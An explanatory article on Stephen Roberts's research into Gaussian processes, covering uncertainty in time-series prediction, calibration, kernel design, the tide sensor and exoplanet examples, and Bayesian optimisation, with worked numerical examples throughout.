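# Stephen Roberts's work on Gaussian processes, Bayesian decisions and uncertainty in machine learning

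## Who Stephen Roberts is and how a Gaussian process expresses uncertainty

Stephen Roberts is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Machine Learning Research Group. Machine learning is the study of algorithms that make predictions by fitting models to data. Roberts works mostly on data recorded over time, such as sensor readings, share prices or the changing brightness of a star, and on methods that estimate how wrong each prediction may be. His group's main tool for this is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. He has a first degree in physics and a doctorate in machine learning, and taught at Imperial College London before Oxford appointed him in 1999, according to his Oxford departmental profile, *Stephen Roberts*. From 2015 to 2021 he directed the Oxford-Man Institute, a centre for quantitative finance.

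In 2016 Roberts and his Oxford colleague Maike Osborne (Michael A. Osborne on the earlier papers) founded Mind Foundry, a company that sells software built on their algorithms. It started with £1.2 million from investors, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* (2016). Oxford describes him as currently a scientific adviser to the company, while Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* lists both him and Osborne as chief science officers. Either role gives him a commercial interest in the methods he studies. Oxford Martin School's *Professor Stephen Roberts* also lists him as a director of its programme on AI threat detection, which looks for signs that an attacker has compromised an AI system. That post may have lapsed, since the University of Oxford's *Research Associate on AI Threat Detection* (2024), a job advertisement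 for the programme, offered a contract only to the end of August 2026.

### Many curves through the same three points

*(Sequential) Non-parametric Bayesian inference for Time Series Modelling* (Roberts, Osborne and colleagues, 2012), the slides of a lecture at the Royal Society, starts with a dot-to-dot puzzle. The dots alone allow many drawings, but a person finds the right one because they already know roughly what pictures look like. Measurements of a time series are like the dots, and the analyst wants the curve that runs through them and continues into the future.

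In *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference* (2012), a draft of their 2013 tutorial, Roberts, Osborne and colleagues illustrate this with three data points, at x = 0, 1 and 2. They fit a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) by least squares, and it passes very close to the data. They then show other curves from the same model that fit almost equally well. These curves stay close together near the points, separate somewhat between them, and spread widely beyond x = 2, which is the region where forecasts are made.

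Curves that pass through the same three points, at x = 0, 1 and 2, can differ widely elsewhere. Adding c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) to any such curve, for any number c, gives another that fits exactly as well, because the added term is zero at all three points. With c = 1, the two curves differ by 0.375 at x = 1.5, by 6 at x = 3 and by 24 at x = 4. Checking the fit more carefully cannot help us choose between them.

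Least squares returns one of these curves and discards the rest. Bayesian inference keeps them all and gives each a weight. The rule for the weights, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, set out in this form, is:

posterior = likelihood × prior / marginal likelihood

The prior is the probability of a curve before any data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the data if that curve were the true one. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every curve and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The prediction at a new point is the average of all the curves' values there, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This averaging is called marginalisation, and the spread of the weighted curves at that point is the uncertainty of the prediction.

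In the three-point example the likelihoods are nearly equal, so the relative weight of any two curves is close to the ratio of their priors. Roberts and colleagues observe that the curves at the edge of the fan bend more, on average, than those in the middle, and they connect the lower weight of the strongly bending curves with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Favouring smoother curves is reasonable for many physical series, but an analyst with grounds to expect sharp bends ought to use a different prior, and would get a wider fan from the same three points. The Bayesian calculation still depends on an assumption about smoothness, but makes it explicit so that a colleague can dispute it.

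### Parametric and non-parametric models

Any such calculation needs a prior over a family of curves. If the analyst knows a good deal about the system, a narrow family may be enough, such as the quartic polynomials in the tutorial's example. A quartic has five coefficients, so learning from data means learning those five numbers. Models with a fixed, finite set of unknowns are called parametric. They are easy to interpret, but they fail when the true function lies outside the family. More data then don't help much, because the posterior concentrates on the best available quartic and the error bars shrink around the wrong curve.

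Often the analyst knows only roughly how the quantity behaves, for example that it changes smoothly, over hours rather than seconds, and by a few degrees rather than hundreds. A non-parametric model starts from this knowledge and puts a probability distribution on the infinite space of functions consistent with it. The name is a little misleading, since such models still have adjustable hyperparameters, such as the time scale and the typical amplitude. These control the general character of the functions without prescribing a formula.

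The boundary between parametric and non-parametric models is also not sharp. Rasmussen and Williams show that Bayesian linear regression is a Gaussian process. For example, if the weights in the straight line f(x) = w₁ + w₂x have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is 1 + xx′. Two exact observations at different values of x determine both weights and leave no uncertainty at any x, however distant. The squared exponential, the most common covariance function in Gaussian process work, corresponds to a regression with infinitely many terms. No finite set of observations can determine the weights on all of them, so some uncertainty always remains away from the data. This is the practical argument for using the non-parametric model when a forecast needs realistic error bars.

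### The prediction formulas

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a multivariate bell curve. *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Broderick, 2026), an MIT tutorial, still uses the 2006 textbook's wording for this definition. Two functions specify the process. The mean function μ(x) is the expected value at x before seeing data, and software commonly sets it to zero. The covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at x and x′ are related.

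Roberts and colleagues build up the method from two values. Suppose the function's values at two times each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. If the first is observed exactly and equals a, the second has mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². Its variance therefore drops from 1 to 0.19 when ρ = 0.9, but stays at 1 when ρ = 0. Prediction with a Gaussian process applies the same step to more variables. Because k gives a covariance for any pair of times, the measurements need not be evenly spaced.

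In the general case there are n measurements, y = (y₁, …, yₙ), at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and the task is to predict the function at a new input x\*. Let K be the n × n matrix whose entries are k(xᵢ, xⱼ), let k\* be the column of covariances between the n inputs and x\*, and let μ be the column of prior means at the n inputs. If the measurements are exact, the function's value at x\* has a Gaussian posterior with

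mean: m\* = μ(x\*) + k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

variance: v\* = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*

The mean starts at its prior expectation and shifts according to how far the measurements fell from their own prior expectations. The factor K⁻¹ accounts for overlap between measurements, so two readings taken at almost the same moment do not count as independent evidence. The data reduce the variance from its prior value.

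Real measurements contain noise. If each has an independent Gaussian error of variance σ², the errors add only to the diagonal of the matrix, so K becomes K + σ²I in both formulas, where I is the identity matrix. The variance v\* then describes the underlying function, and the variance of a new noisy measurement at x\* is v\* + σ². *Gaussian Processes*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, notes that these results are exact for both exact observations and additive Gaussian noise. Inverting the matrix takes computing time proportional to n³, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight, and the 2012 lecture listed scalability as one of the group's major challenges.

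The variance formula does not contain y, so as long as the hyperparameters stay fixed, the measured values do not affect the width of the error bars. That width depends on the kernel and on where the measurements were taken.

### One observation, worked through

In the tutorial, the squared exponential kernel is k(x, x′) = h² exp(−(x − x′)²/λ²), where h sets the amplitude of the function and λ the time scale over which it varies. (Rasmussen and Williams put a factor of ½ inside the exponential, so for the same kernel their length-scale is λ/√2.) In a simple example, h = 1, λ = 1, the prior mean is 0, and there is a single measurement, y = 1 at x = 0, with noise variance 0.1. The matrix K + σ²I is then the number 1.1, and everything can be calculated by hand.

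At x\* = 0.5 the covariance with the measured point is exp(−0.25) = 0.779. The mean is 0.779/1.1 = 0.71. The variance is 1 − 0.779²/1.1 = 0.449, so the standard deviation is 0.67. Repeating the calculation at other points gives this table, where each interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the underlying function.

| x\* | Covariance with the measured point | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
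|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.32 to 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.60 to 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.33 | 0.94 | −1.50 to 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.94 to 1.98 |

At x = 0 the mean is 0.91 rather than 1, because the model attributes part of the reading to noise. Without noise, the mean there would be exactly 1 and the standard deviation 0, and at x = 0.5 the mean would be 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.63. By x = 2 the measurement has almost no effect, so the prediction is nearly back to the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

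This return to the prior attracts most people to the method. The three-point spline gives a single line beyond the data, while the Gaussian process gives a wide band. But h sets the width of that band far from the data, and somebody chose h or estimated it from the data. If the real series can wander up to 10, an interval from −1.94 to 1.98 is too narrow.

The time scale λ matters as much. With λ = 2 instead of 1, the same measurement gives a standard deviation of 0.44 at x = 0.5, and with λ = 0.5 it gives 0.94. If λ were 1 and the reading at x = 0 had been 5, nearly five standard deviations from the prior mean, the mean at x = 0.5 would have risen to 3.54, but the standard deviation would have stayed at 0.67. A human analyst would take such a reading as a hint that the model was wrong. In the formulas, it can widen the error bars only if the analyst re-estimates the hyperparameters.

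### Calibration

Whether error bars can be trusted is therefore an empirical question. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time and its 50% intervals about half the time.

When the data come from the assumed process, with the assumed hyperparameters and noise, the formulas automatically give calibrated intervals. The intervals can be miscalibrated under model misspecification, a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the data. Suppose the function in the example varies with λ = 0.5, but the analyst has assumed λ = 1. Given the reading of 1 at x = 0, the correct distribution at x = 0.5 has mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.94. The analyst's 95% interval, from −0.60 to 2.02, then has only about an 81% probability of containing the function's value, and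 the analyst could not tell this from the calculation.

To check calibration, one computes an interval for each value in data the model has not seen and counts how many values fall inside their intervals. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, but their true standard deviation is twice the one the model states. The usual rough 95% interval, plus or minus two stated standard deviations, is then only plus or minus one true standard deviation and covers about 68% of cases. The 50% interval covers about 26%. Counting at several levels is useful because a model can be right at one level and wrong at another.

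The held-out values are normally noisy measurements, so the interval must include the noise variance too. Leaving it out makes a good model look overconfident. At x = 0 in the example, the 95% interval for the function would contain only about 82% of new measurements, even if all the model's assumptions were true.

Coverage is also a weak test by itself. In the example, a forecaster who always quoted the prior interval, −1.96 to 1.96, would be perfectly calibrated over many series drawn from that prior, even though the forecasts ignored the measurement. The width of the intervals therefore has to be checked too. It also helps to measure coverage separately for predictions close to the data and far from them, because intervals that are too wide in one place and too narrow in another can still average 95% coverage.

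How reliably we can judge calibration also depends on the number of predictions. Out of 100 independent predictions, a calibrated model's 95% intervals will contain the truth 95 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. A count of 92 is therefore consistent with good calibration, while 68 is strong evidence against it. With only 20 predictions, a calibrated model will miss three or more about 8% of the time, so a poor score may be bad luck. Calibration is harder to judge in time series because errors close together in time tend to be similar, so a hundred forecasts issued a minute apart may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

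## How the 2013 tutorial models time series, and what its examples showed

Roberts and Osborne explained how to apply these formulas to real series in *Gaussian processes for time-series modelling* (2013), a tutorial they wrote with Ebden, Reece, Gibson and Aigrain for the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. Gibson and Aigrain worked in Oxford's astrophysics department, and the examples range from tide gauges to planets around other stars. Roberts and colleagues argue that knowledge of the system motivates the choice of kernel, though the choice can look subjective.

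### From knowledge of a system to a kernel

The squared exponential kernel assumes a very smooth function. That may suit the temperature of a large tank of water, but not a share price. The Matérn family of kernels has an extra hyperparameter, ν, that controls roughness. With d for the time between two points and ℓ for the time scale, two of its members, as given by Kitagawa (2026) in *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, are:

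ν = 1/2: k = h² exp(−d/ℓ)

ν = 3/2: k = h² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

As ν increases, the family approaches the squared exponential.

Paths with ν = 1/2 are continuous but not differentiable, so they have no definite slope. With h = ℓ = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) change over 0.01 time units is 0.14, which is a slope of 14. Over 0.0001 time units the change is 0.014, which is a slope of 141, and the slope keeps growing as the interval shrinks. For the squared exponential with λ = 1, the typical slope settles at 1.4. Kitagawa compared the two on 200 readings of a ship's rolling motion, using 70 to fit the models and the rest to test them. The squared exponential predicted the test readings much better, as one might expect for something as heavy as a ship.

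For a series that repeats with period T, the tutorial has a periodic kernel:

k = h² exp(−sin²(πd/T) / 2w²)

Here w controls how complicated the pattern within one cycle can be. Two points a whole number of periods apart have correlation 1, so the function repeats exactly for ever. Few real cycles do. Dark spots on a rotating star, for example, come back into view with each rotation, but they also grow and fade. The quasi-periodic kernel allows for this by multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared exponential:

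k = h² exp(−sin²(πd/T) / 2w² − d²/λ²)

If T is 1 day and λ is 10 days, the correlation is 0.99 after one day, 0.37 after ten and 0.02 after twenty. Under the model, tomorrow's cycle should therefore look much like today's, but today's cycle is almost no help in predicting the cycle's shape three weeks from now.

Sums and products of valid kernels are also valid kernels, so analysts can build complicated kernels from simple ones. A sum describes a series made of independent components, which the analyst can estimate separately. Kitagawa used a sum to split a seasonal economic series into a trend, smooth local variation and a yearly cycle. In a product, two points are strongly correlated only if they are strongly correlated under both kernels. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.09, whereas a sum with equal weights would give 0.5.

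Roberts and colleagues fitted one noisy series with a squared exponential plus a periodic kernel, and the forecast continued the oscillation past the last data point with narrow error bars. The error bars are narrow largely because the kernel assumes the oscillation will continue. If it stopped the next day, they would be wrong, and the earlier data might have shown no sign of the change. Each added kernel component also adds hyperparameters to estimate.

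### Changepoints and faulty sensors

The Matérn, periodic and quasi-periodic kernels are all stationary, so the covariance depends only on the time between two points. A changepoint breaks this assumption. The tutorial's most drastic remedy is to use one kernel for pairs of points before the changepoint, another for pairs after it, and a covariance of zero for pairs on opposite sides. Data from before the changepoint then have no effect on forecasts made after it.

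Milder changepoint models keep the curve continuous and change only one property, such as the time scale λ. Suppose λ is 10 before the changepoint and 2 after it. A point 5 time units before the change and another 1 unit after it are 5/10 + 1/2 = 1 scaled unit apart, so their squared exponential correlation is exp(−1) = 0.37. Old data still help with the forecast, but their influence fades faster once the series has sped up.

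The model treats the date of the change as another hyperparameter with its own posterior distribution, so the analyst doesn't need to know it in advance. The tutorial's example is the annual minimum level of the Nile from AD 622 to 1284, where the model finds a change around AD 720. Egypt's rulers had built a new gauge on the island of Roda in 715, so the change was probably in the measurements rather than the river.

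Sensor faults need a similar treatment, except that the fault affects the readings and not the underlying quantity. The tutorial covers a constant bias, a sensor stuck at one value, and a drift in which the error grows gradually. These faults destroy different amounts of information. Suppose the quantity has prior variance 1 and a healthy reading has noise variance 0.1. One healthy reading reduces the variance to 0.09. If the sensor has an unknown bias with variance 4, the same reading reduces it only to 0.80, but the difference between two biased readings still shows how far the quantity has risen or fallen, because the bias cancels. A stuck sensor leaves the variance at 1. Drift is the hardest fault to handle with a single sensor, because a slow error looks the same as a slow real change. Separating them requires a second sensor or firm prior knowledge of how fast the quantity can move.

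### The tide test

The tutorial's main numerical test used five days of tide heights from four sensors on the south coast of England. It compared the root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared error) of four ways of predicting the heights.

| Method | Root-mean-square error (m) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.75 |
| Kalman filter | 0.17 |
| Independent Gaussian process for each sensor | 0.087 |
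| Joint Gaussian process for all four sensors | 0.038 |

Repeating the last value is a very weak baseline for predicting a tide, which is always rising or falling. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that tracks a hidden state and corrects its estimate with each new measurement, is a more informative comparison. Its error was more than four times that of the joint model. But a Kalman filter's accuracy depends on the model of motion it uses, and some Gaussian processes can themselves run as Kalman filters, so the gap reflects the choice of model more than the choice of algorithm.

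The joint model's error was 56% lower than the independent models'. Its kernel multiplies a covariance over time by a covariance between sensors, and allows for the tide reaching some sensors later than others. Modelling the sensors jointly matters most when one drops out, as happened during the test. An independent model can then only continue the tidal pattern from that sensor's earlier readings. The joint model can also use readings from neighbouring sensors, which will show if a strong wind is holding the water below its usual level along a whole stretch of coast.

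The two-variable rule from the previous section illustrates the benefit. Suppose departures from the regular tide have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and departures at two sites have a correlation of 0.95. If one sensor has stopped reporting and the other reads 0.5 m below the regular tide, the best estimate for the missing reading is 0.475 m below it, and the standard deviation falls from 0.3 m to 0.09 m. The same correlation could make the estimate worse if the reporting sensor had a fault that the model did not allow for.

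The table measures only the accuracy of point predictions. Multiplying every error bar by ten would leave all four numbers unchanged, so the test does not show whether the models' 95% intervals contained 95% of the tide heights. It also covers only one five-day period. The results are good evidence that sharing information between sensors improves predictions, but they do not test the error bars, which matter at least as much as accuracy to the case for Gaussian processes.

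### Planets and noise

In most of these examples the mean function is zero or a simple trend, and the kernel describes most of the structure in the data. In the tutorial's astronomy example, the mean function instead describes the slight dip in a star's light during a transit, when a planet passes in front of it. A planet with a tenth of the star's radius blocks about 1% of the light. Astronomers know the shape of the dip from geometry, and the planet's size is one of the mean function's parameters. The Gaussian process describes the instrument's noise, which drifts slowly instead of varying independently from one exposure to the next.

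If an analysis ignores that wandering, its result looks too certain. If 100 measurements have independent errors with standard deviation 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.33. An astronomer who assumed independence would report error bars less than a third of the correct width.

Roberts and his colleagues applied these ideas to a reported planet that did not exist. In 2012 Dumusque and colleagues announced a planet of about Earth's mass orbiting Alpha Centauri B, which would have been the closest known planet outside the solar system. A planet pulls its star back and forth, and Dumusque's team found a regular motion of 0.51 metres per second, with a period of 3.24 days, in 459 measurements of the star's velocity over four years. To isolate this signal, they had removed hundreds of metres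 per second of orbital motion caused by the companion star and a few metres per second of disturbance from activity on the star's surface.

Rajpaul, Aigrain, Osborne, Reece and Roberts first modelled the star's activity with a Gaussian process and found that activity alone could explain the velocities. They did not conclude that the planet was absent, partly because they could not explain the origin of the 3.24-day signal. Rajpaul, Aigrain and Roberts (2015), in *Ghost in the time series*, traced it to the timing of the telescope's observations. Observing times have periodic patterns, and sampling even a smooth trend at irregular times introduces a periodic signal into the data. When they sampled 10,000 random polynomials at the original observing times, the strongest period between about 1.1 and 13.5 days was 3.249 days in every case. Other periods in the observing schedule happened to match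 the star's rotation, so removing the activity also suppressed them and made the 3.24-day signal stand out.

For their decisive test, they simulated realistic stellar activity using a Gaussian process with a quasi-periodic kernel trained on the real data. They added the companion's pull, the long-term magnetic variation and random noise, but no planet, and sampled the result at the original observation times. The 2012 model still produced a planetary signal, with a period of 3.2358 days and an amplitude of 0.46 metres per second. They repeated the test ten times with different random choices and got the same period each time. Other astronomers have accepted the result. *A model Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone of α Centauri A/B* (2021), for example, describes the 2012 detection as an artefact of the observational technique.

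A better noise model did not settle on its own whether the planet was real, and neither did Bayesian model comparison. The comparison favoured the planet by a factor of about 100,000 on the real data, and by about the same factor on synthetic data that contained no planet. Model comparison only ranks the models it is given, and neither of these accounted for the effect of the observing times. Running the whole analysis on the synthetic data exposed the error because the right answer was known, and the Gaussian process helped by making those data realistic.

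### Averaging over hyperparameters

A common shortcut is to choose the hyperparameters that make the observed data most probable, and then to treat them as known. The tutorial recommends marginalising over them instead. If θ stands for all the hyperparameters, the prediction is

p(y\* | data) = ∫ p(y\* | data, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The single reading of 1 at x = 0 from the previous section shows why this matters. One reading gives no information about the time scale, so if λ = 0.5, 1 and 2 were equally likely before it, they still are. At x = 0.5 these three values give standard deviations of 0.94, 0.67 and 0.44, as before, and means of 0.33, 0.71 and 0.85. The averaged prediction has mean 0.63 and standard deviation 0.75, which includes the spread of the three means. An analyst who had used only λ = 2 would have reported a standard deviation of 0.44.

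A single best fit of the hyperparameters can predict very badly, especially when data are scarce. With 50 of the 200 ship readings, Kitagawa's best-fitting hyperparameters gave the held-out readings a log probability density of −98.8, while other values reached 58.9. With 70 readings the gap was far smaller, 58.8 against 69.3. Kitagawa found the better values by looking at the held-out data, so no forecaster could have used them.

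Another remedy, which takes less computation than full marginalisation, is to keep a single estimate of the hyperparameters but constrain it with a prior. Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2020), in *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors*, learned such priors from 350 monthly series, then forecast about 2,650 other monthly and quarterly series. They scored whole predictive distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. On the quarterly series of one forecasting competition, their Gaussian process had a median score of 0.39 with the priors and 0.59 without them, compared with 0.44 for ARIMA and 0.47 for exponential smoothing, two standard statistical methods.

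Marginalisation is harder because the integral usually has no exact solution. Roberts's group often approximates it with Bayesian quadrature, which chooses a limited number of hyperparameter settings to try. Each setting needs its own matrix inversion, so the time each inversion takes soon matters.

### The cost of more data

The time needed to invert the covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of data points. If 1,000 points take one second, 10,000 take about 17 minutes and 100,000 take more than 11 days. In a joint model of four sensors, inverting the single matrix takes 16 times the work of inverting four separate ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest dropping old observations that no longer help much, which trades some accuracy for speed.

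Time series allow an exact alternative. If ν = 1/2, the correlation over a gap of a + b is exp(−(a + b)/ℓ), which equals exp(−a/ℓ) × exp(−b/ℓ). So once the latest value of the function is known, earlier values add nothing to the forecast, and the computer can discard them. This is called the Markov property. Smoother functions lack it because their slope also helps predict where they go next. But a Matérn process with ν = p + 1/2 is Markov if the state includes the function's value and its first p derivatives.

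Kom Samo and Roberts (2015), in *p-Markov Gaussian Processes for Scalable and Expressive Online Bayesian Nonparametric Time Series Forecasting*, built a general forecasting method on this. Their kernel is a sum of Matérn kernels, each multiplied by a cosine, and such sums can approximate any stationary kernel as closely as desired. The model runs as a Kalman filter that gives the same predictions as the full Gaussian process. With p = 2 and ten kernels in the sum, the state has 60 entries however long the series is, so the time and memory needed for each new observation stay constant. Total computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of observations.

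The method is exact when the hyperparameters are known. To learn them as data arrive, Kom Samo and Roberts adjust a single running estimate whenever a new observation looks improbable, so this version omits the averaging that the tutorial recommends. On atmospheric carbon dioxide and airline passenger numbers, the method's average error was 0.52 in normalised units, against 0.77 for the best of several simple autoregressive models. These tests were modest, because the carbon dioxide series had only 607 points, few enough for the ordinary method to handle easily, and the scores again did not account for the error bars.

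### Gaussian processes beside pretrained forecasters

Since the tutorial appeared, forecasters have turned to pretrained models, neural networks trained on large collections of series and applied to new ones without further fitting. An ordinary Gaussian process must be fitted anew to each series. *Probabilistic Data-Driven Modelling of Astrophysical Transients* (2026) identifies this as a serious limitation for surveys of exploding and flaring stars. Different kinds of object need different kernels, most objects have few observations, and nothing learned from one object is carried over to the next.

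Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, address this by estimating the mean function and kernel directly from past series, without choosing a formula. They compared 16 methods on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting datasets, again scoring the whole predictive distribution. Some of the average ranks, where lower is better, were:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
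| Gaussian process, squared exponential kernel | 12.36 |
| Gaussian process, spectral mixture kernel | 10.87 |
| Repeat the last season | 9.68 |
| ARIMA | 8.62 |
| Gaussian process, prior learned from past series | 7.56 |
| PatchTST, a neural network | 3.13 |

The standard Gaussian process did worse than repeating the last season, but it used the default kernel, which the tutorial would not recommend alone for seasonal data. The learned prior's result challenges the tutorial more directly. On the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, its error was 21.5% lower than that of a kernel an expert had designed for that series. One series is weak evidence, but it suggests that learning the kernel may work better than choosing it by reasoning when plenty of past data exist.

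Lin and colleagues left pretrained models out of the table. They acknowledge that these models define the state of the art, but warn that they may struggle on series unlike their training data. *Chronos-2* (2026), which presents one of the leading models, reports a skill score of 51.4 for the model's probabilistic forecasts on GIFT-Eval, meaning an error roughly half that of repeating the last season. Pretrained models are now the stronger choice for routine forecasting of many ordinary series. Gaussian processes still have an advantage when data are few or irregular and the analyst knows something specific, such as the shape of a transit.

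Gaussian processes are now also used to generate training data for pretrained forecasters that compete with them. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) describes how KernelSynth, a generator developed for the first Chronos model, combines simple kernels at random and draws artificial series from the resulting processes. *Reverso* (2026), another pretrained forecaster, combines up to five kernels at a time by addition or multiplication, and includes the Matérn family.

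Evidence on the calibration of pretrained models is mixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that five of them were consistently better calibrated than two baseline models and had no general tendency towards over- or under-confidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models, none of them a Gaussian process, and finds widespread miscalibration. Part of the difference is due to method. Adler and colleagues pooled all the steps of a forecast, so errors at different steps could cancel. Checking each step separately raised the measured error by 40% on average. Some failures were clear even without this check. For example, the 80% intervals of one model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes.

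On one set of Seattle traffic data, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes, and a simple correction fitted to earlier forecasts raised this to 91%. Such corrections helped less when the errors depended on the forecast itself. When the model Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its predicted 10th percentile, although its average coverage looked good.

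## How uncertainty guides the choice of what to measure or try next

A model's error bars can guide the choice of what to measure next, because they show where a new reading would reduce the uncertainty most. This matters when measurements are slow or use limited resources. A remote sensor uses battery power for each reading, and testing a new layout of weather stations can take a month. Roberts and his co-authors used Gaussian processes to decide which readings to take (active data selection) and which inputs to try in search of the best one (Bayesian optimisation).

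### Deciding when to read a sensor

In active data selection, the computer repeatedly predicts the current value at every sensor and compares the uncertainty with a tolerance. When the uncertainty reaches the tolerance, the computer takes a reading from whichever sensor will keep the uncertainty acceptable for longest, then updates the model. In *Towards Real-Time Information Processing of Sensor Network Data*, Osborne, Roberts and colleagues presented an early algorithm for deciding when to take a reading and from which sensor. If the hyperparameters are fixed, the variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so the computer can plan the next reading without guessing what any sensor will show.

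The plan depends on the hyperparameters. Suppose a quantity follows the squared exponential kernel with h = 1 and λ = 1, and an exact reading arrives at time 0. After a time t the standard deviation is √(1 − exp(−2t²)), which reaches a tolerance of 0.5 at t = 0.38. With λ = 2 the computer can wait until t = 0.76 to take another reading. If it uses λ = 2 when the true value is 1, it still calculates a standard deviation of 0.5 at t = 0.76, but even the best forecast from the first reading would have a standard deviation of 0.83. The computer then takes too few readings, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

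Roberts and colleagues simulated the method by replaying detailed recordings from the four tide sensors of their prediction test. At each moment the model had only the readings it had already requested. To keep the uncertainty below 10 cm, independent models of the four sensors needed 358 readings, while the joint model needed 119. The joint model took many readings at first, while it learned how the sensors were related. After that it relied mainly on the two sensors that the tide reaches about ten minutes earlier.

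The 10 cm is the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. As with the prediction test, Roberts and colleagues don't report how often the true tide lay within the error bars, so it is unclear whether 119 readings were enough.

A fixed tolerance also works badly when a sensor breaks, as Osborne's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Sequential Prediction, Optimisation and Quadrature* (2010), points out. The uncertainty stays above the tolerance whatever the broken sensor reports, so the computer constantly requests useless readings from it. Osborne's alternative takes a reading only if it should reduce the total standard deviation by more than a set amount. In recorded data from a tide sensor that stuck at 4 m, this rule sampled the sensor less often until the fault seemed to be over.

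With a penalty of 0.2 m per reading, the joint tide model took 192 readings and the independent models took 297. That is 35% fewer, compared with 67% fewer under the tolerance rule. The joint model also took more readings from the Chimet sensor than from any other, although under the tolerance rule it had taken none from Chimet in the period plotted. Which sensor is most informative therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines the goal. For wind speed, where the sensors were only weakly correlated, the joint model took almost as many readings as the independent models (451 against 454).

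### Searching for the best input

Garnett's textbook *Bayesian Optimization* describes the method as a way to optimise functions that are slow or expensive to evaluate. The function might be the error of a machine learning model as its settings vary, or the cost of running a factory process at different temperatures. The search starts with a few trials and fits a Gaussian process to the results. At each untried input, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation, and a formula turns these into a score for how useful a trial there would be. The search then runs the trial with the highest score, updates the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

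The idea is older than the Oxford group's work. Jonas Močkus proposed it in 1974, when computers were too slow to use it in full, and Donald Jones and colleagues made it practical in 1998 with an algorithm called EGO, for efficient global optimisation. Their score is the expected improvement. If the aim is to minimise the function, the best value so far is η, and the model predicts mean m and standard deviation s at some input, then

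expected improvement = (η − m) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (η − m)/s

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The score rises when the predicted mean falls, and also when the uncertainty grows. For a best value so far of 1.0:

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.108 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.229 |
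| B, if the model is overconfident | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |

Option A has an 84% chance of beating the best value, and option B only 40%. The rule still chooses B because B could beat it by much more. If the model underestimates B's standard deviation as 0.1, B's score falls almost to zero and the search does not try B. A smaller error would also change the choice, since A scores higher whenever the estimate of B's standard deviation is below about 0.48.

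Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it keeps the computer from collecting the data that would correct it. If the computer never tries B, it gets no result that could show B's error bar was too narrow. An error bar that is too wide usually leads only to a wasted trial, after which the model narrows it.

### Optimisation as a series of decisions

In *Gaussian processes for global optimization* (2009), Osborne, Garnett and Roberts framed the search for a function's minimum as a sequence of decisions. The loss is the function value that the search finally reports. If one trial remains and it returns y, the loss is the smaller of y and η, the lowest value found so far. The expected loss is then η minus the expected improvement, so minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising the expected improvement.

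Their method averages over hyperparameters, whereas EGO uses a single estimate of them. Suppose two settings are equally probable, one giving B a standard deviation of 0.8 and the other 0.1, and A's score is the same under both. B's average score is 0.115, higher than A's 0.108. A search using only the second setting would have ranked B below A.

When several trials remain, the one-step rule undervalues a trial that is unlikely to beat the best result so far but would reveal a lot about the function. Two-step lookahead corrects this. For each candidate, the computer draws possible results, updates the model on each, finds the best second trial and averages the expected final loss. Osborne estimated that this takes several thousand times as long as looking one step ahead. In *GLASSES*, González, Osborne and Lawrence later noted that most methods still considered only the next trial and that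 the exceptions could handle only a handful of future ones, and they presented an algorithm that considers dozens.

The 2009 paper also used derivatives to solve a numerical problem that arises when a search's trials cluster near a minimum. With λ = 1, values at two points 0.01 apart have a correlation of 0.9999, so two rows of the covariance matrix are almost identical and rounding errors can make the calculation inaccurate. The method replaces the second value with a slope. For example, if the function is 1.30 at x = 0.50 and 1.28 at x = 0.52, the model keeps the value 1.30 and adds a slope of −1 at x = 0.51. Under the usual kernels, a function's slope at a point is uncorrelated with its value there, so the rows are no longer alike. If a simulator supplies derivatives, the model can use them in the same way.

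According to the thesis, Osborne and Garnett developed the core theory of the optimisation method together, Garnett ran the experiments, and Roberts provided "some initial problem motivation". For a related paper on active data selection, Osborne was responsible for the new theory, and Roberts supplied some of the data and general theory.

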